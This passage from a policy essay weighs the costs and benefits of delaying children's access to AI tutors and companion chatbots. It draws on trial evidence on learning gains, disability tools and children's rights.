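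The longest trial had a smaller effect. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the Khan Academy learning website, and found gains similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. These pupils would have lost almost nothing by waiting for the AI tutor, as long as they kept the older software. Walker and colleagues also describe a trial with 6,997 American pupils in which an AI tutor's hints slowed practice and brought no overall gain on a later test.

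*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compares 14 experiments that tested students without AI afterwards. Five involved school-age learners. Of these, only the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials, where teachers ran the sessions, showed clear gains. Physics pupils at a Chinese high school and young people learning to program showed no clear benefit on tests right after the course, and Turkish pupils did worse after practising with a standard chatbot. Teacher supervision may explain the difference, but so may the shortage of good alternatives in Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

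These trials cannot show how much a child would permanently lose by starting a year late. According to Walker and colleagues, researchers have not yet established whether any of the gains last. If the gains fade within months, most of the loss from waiting would also be temporary.

### Benefits that reach children through adults

An adults-first rule keeps children from using a system themselves, but their teachers still can. The best evidence that this can help is the American trial of Tutor CoPilot, software that suggested what a tutor might say next. Pupils gained most when their tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings. In an older South Korean trial with 2,220 pupils, results improved when home tutors received weekly AI reports on each pupil's progress.

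Other help for teachers may never benefit pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a ten-week trial with 464 teachers in 108 English schools. Teachers with an AI planning tool saved about 49 minutes a week, but fewer than one in five thought the tool had meaningfully influenced their teaching. The saved time benefits pupils only if teachers spend it on them.

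AI can harm children even when it reaches them through an adult. In a Turkish trial that Walker and colleagues reviewed, 193 teachers got a general AI assistant for a semester. They mostly used it to produce materials, which they hardly revised. Average exam scores did not change, but pupils became less motivated and less confident, and the pupils of weaker teachers scored lower.

Children can also benefit from AI that doctors and parents use. A doctor might use AI to read a child's scan, or a parent might ask a chatbot how to explain a divorce to a six-year-old. An adults-first rule would allow both, although software trained on adult scans may misread a child's.

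The English trial falls between direct use and use through an adult, because the pupil was chatting with an AI but a tutor read each message first. A strict adults-first rule could allow that, but it would have stopped the lessons in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where pupils typed to the chatbot themselves. A rule that let children use AI in a class run by a trained teacher would keep most of the measured benefit.

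### Children for whom waiting costs more

The usual argument for urgency concerns children who have no tutor. In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported that AI tuition was less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the British government nevertheless plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, and that researchers warn the evidence is "lacking". A family that can pay for a human tutor has little reason to hurry, but an AI tutor may still be a large improvement for a pupil who would otherwise have none.

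However, in Africa the pupils who were furthest behind gained least. In Sierra Leone the average gain was 0.26 SD, but it was about 0.2 SD smaller for each standard deviation a pupil started below average, so a pupil one standard deviation behind would have gained only about 0.06 SD. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes gained more, perhaps because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. Early access could help poor children a little but widen the gap between them and their classmates.

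Results elsewhere may differ. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies. In one, a little AI maths practice may have helped struggling American middle schoolers; in the other, an AI assistant lowered college students' grades. The tools were different, but the contrast suggests that results in adults should not decide when pupils may start. The earlier Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), described the effect of AI on educational equity as largely unexamined, and the November update added little.

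A disabled child may need software to take part in a lesson at all. There is good evidence that some older tools help. In a 2014 trial led by Connie Kasari, 61 autistic children aged 5 to 8 who spoke few words received language therapy. Those who also had a speech-generating device communicated more than those who had therapy alone. A 2018 review by Sarah Wood and colleagues found that software that reads text aloud modestly improved comprehension for pupils with reading disabilities.

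Neither study tested generative AI, which might predict a whole sentence from two symbols a child has touched, or put a difficult page into simpler words. A delay would deny children any improvement this software offers over what they already use. These studies can't show how large that improvement is, but it could be very large for a child whose current device takes a minute to produce a sentence. A rule that delayed every product containing generative AI would also delay these tools, so it should exempt those that a therapist or school supplies for a disability. The exemption should not cover an AI companion added to the same tablet.

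Some children also turn to chatbots for help they cannot ask for at home, for example because a parent is violent or would reject a gay son. A rule that lets parents unlock access does not help these children. In a 2025 survey by RAND researchers, more than 90% of young people who had used chatbots for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. This suggests that they value the advice, but it doesn't show that the advice made them safer. Similarly, students in the trials that Walker and colleagues reviewed often liked AI tools that taught them nothing extra. How much a child loses by waiting also depends on whether they would otherwise call a helpline, talk to a school counsellor, or tell nobody.

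### What children's rights add

Another argument, separate from test scores, is that children have a right to take part in the digital world. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child set this out in General Comment 25 (2021), which explains how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. The comment is not binding, but the Convention is binding on every country that has ratified it. The United States has not ratified it.

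Under the comment, governments owe children both access and protection. They should make sure all children can use digital technology in ways that are meaningful to them, help disabled children get assistive technology, and let children find health information and support. They must also protect children from violence, exploitation and manipulation. Restrictions meant to protect children should not needlessly cut them off from information or invade their privacy.

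The Convention also refers to a child's "evolving capacities", meaning that children should make more decisions for themselves as they become able to. The committee accepts that risks and opportunities online change with age, and that very young children may need extra precautions. Granting access gradually fits these principles better than a ban that ends at 18. In its guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, UNICEF likewise asks governments and companies for both safety and inclusion.

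However, a right to education or information does not entitle children to any particular product. A government could respect both rights while keeping companion chatbots from twelve-year-olds, if the children had other ways to learn and get help. The argument from these rights is stronger against a ban on all AI, which would remove useful products along with dangerous ones. It also shifts the burden of proof to a government that makes children wait, which should be able to say what danger it is avoiding and why a milder rule would not be enough.

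### A year's delay of a reading tutor and of a companion

Suppose a school can introduce a supervised AI reading tutor now or in a year. The most relevant evidence comes from Coursemojo, a tool used in American sixth-grade English lessons. It asks pupils questions about their reading and comments on their answers. In the first of two studies described by Walker and colleagues, which covered 2,045 pupils, those who used the tool scored about 8 points higher on a state test than those who had ordinary lessons. In the second, with 2,771 pupils, users scored 10.5 points higher on a different state test but no higher on a separate assessment. Researchers did not assign the tool at random, so the schools that used it may have differed from the others in other ways.

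The randomised trials give a rough range for the size of the loss. If half of 1,000 pupils would reach the expected reading standard without the tutor, and scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.07 SD, as in Tennessee maths, would help about 28 more reach it. A gain of 0.24 SD, as in Nigerian English, would help about 95 more. If the tutor instead gave away answers and lowered scores by 0.19 SD, as Contractor and Reyes calculate for the standard chatbot in Turkey, about 75 fewer would reach the standard. The school could discover this with an end-of-term exam taken without AI, then drop the tutor and reteach the material.

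Waiting a year would bring some knowledge in return. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials for spring and summer 2027 in up to 134 secondary schools in England, covering maths homework, science revision and biology. A ban would prevent these trials unless it exempted research. The trials also test pupils after a few weeks, so they would not show what happens over several years.

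A companion chatbot is harder to assess because its benefits to children are as uncertain as its harms. Both trials of AI for well-being and social support in the November review involved university students. In one, 134 students talked to an AI companion or kept a journal for two weeks, and the companion users became more socially confident. In the other, 486 students used a well-being app or received their usual care for six weeks. The app reduced loneliness but had no clear effect on depression or anxiety. Both products had a therapeutic purpose, unlike a typical commercial companion.

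Researchers still have no reliable rate of serious injury from AI companions. Suppose, for example, that a companion makes 100 of every 1,000 teenagers less lonely, and a regulator would accept one serious injury for every 20 teenagers it helps. By that standard, the companion is worth releasing if it seriously injures fewer than 5 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a trial with 600 teenagers and no serious injuries would be just large enough to rule out, with about 95% confidence, a rate above 5 in 1,000 over the length of the trial.

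| | Supervised reading tutor | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What a year's delay costs 1,000 children | Perhaps 28 to 95 fewer reach the standard that year | Unknown; short trials found some benefits for university students |
| What the delay prevents | Weaker unaided work, if the tutor is badly designed | Dependence and rare severe injuries, at an unknown rate |
| How soon someone would notice the harm | Within a term, if the school tests pupils without AI | Possibly not for years |
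| What researchers could learn in the year | Which designs help over several weeks | Whether serious injury is common, if someone runs a supervised trial |

On this evidence, delaying the tutor deprives children of a modest benefit that researchers can at least estimate, and it prevents a harm that a school can catch. The companion's benefit is unproven, and its harm could be permanent. A school therefore has a good case for starting the tutor now with a few classes, while the companion should wait for a trial.

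Neither delay would keep children away from AI altogether. The Education Endowment Foundation cites a survey in which two-thirds of British 13- to 18-year-olds already used AI to support their literacy and learning. A pupil who has to wait for the reading tutor may do her homework with a general chatbot that gives her the answers, and a teenager who cannot have an AI companion may confide in the same chatbot.
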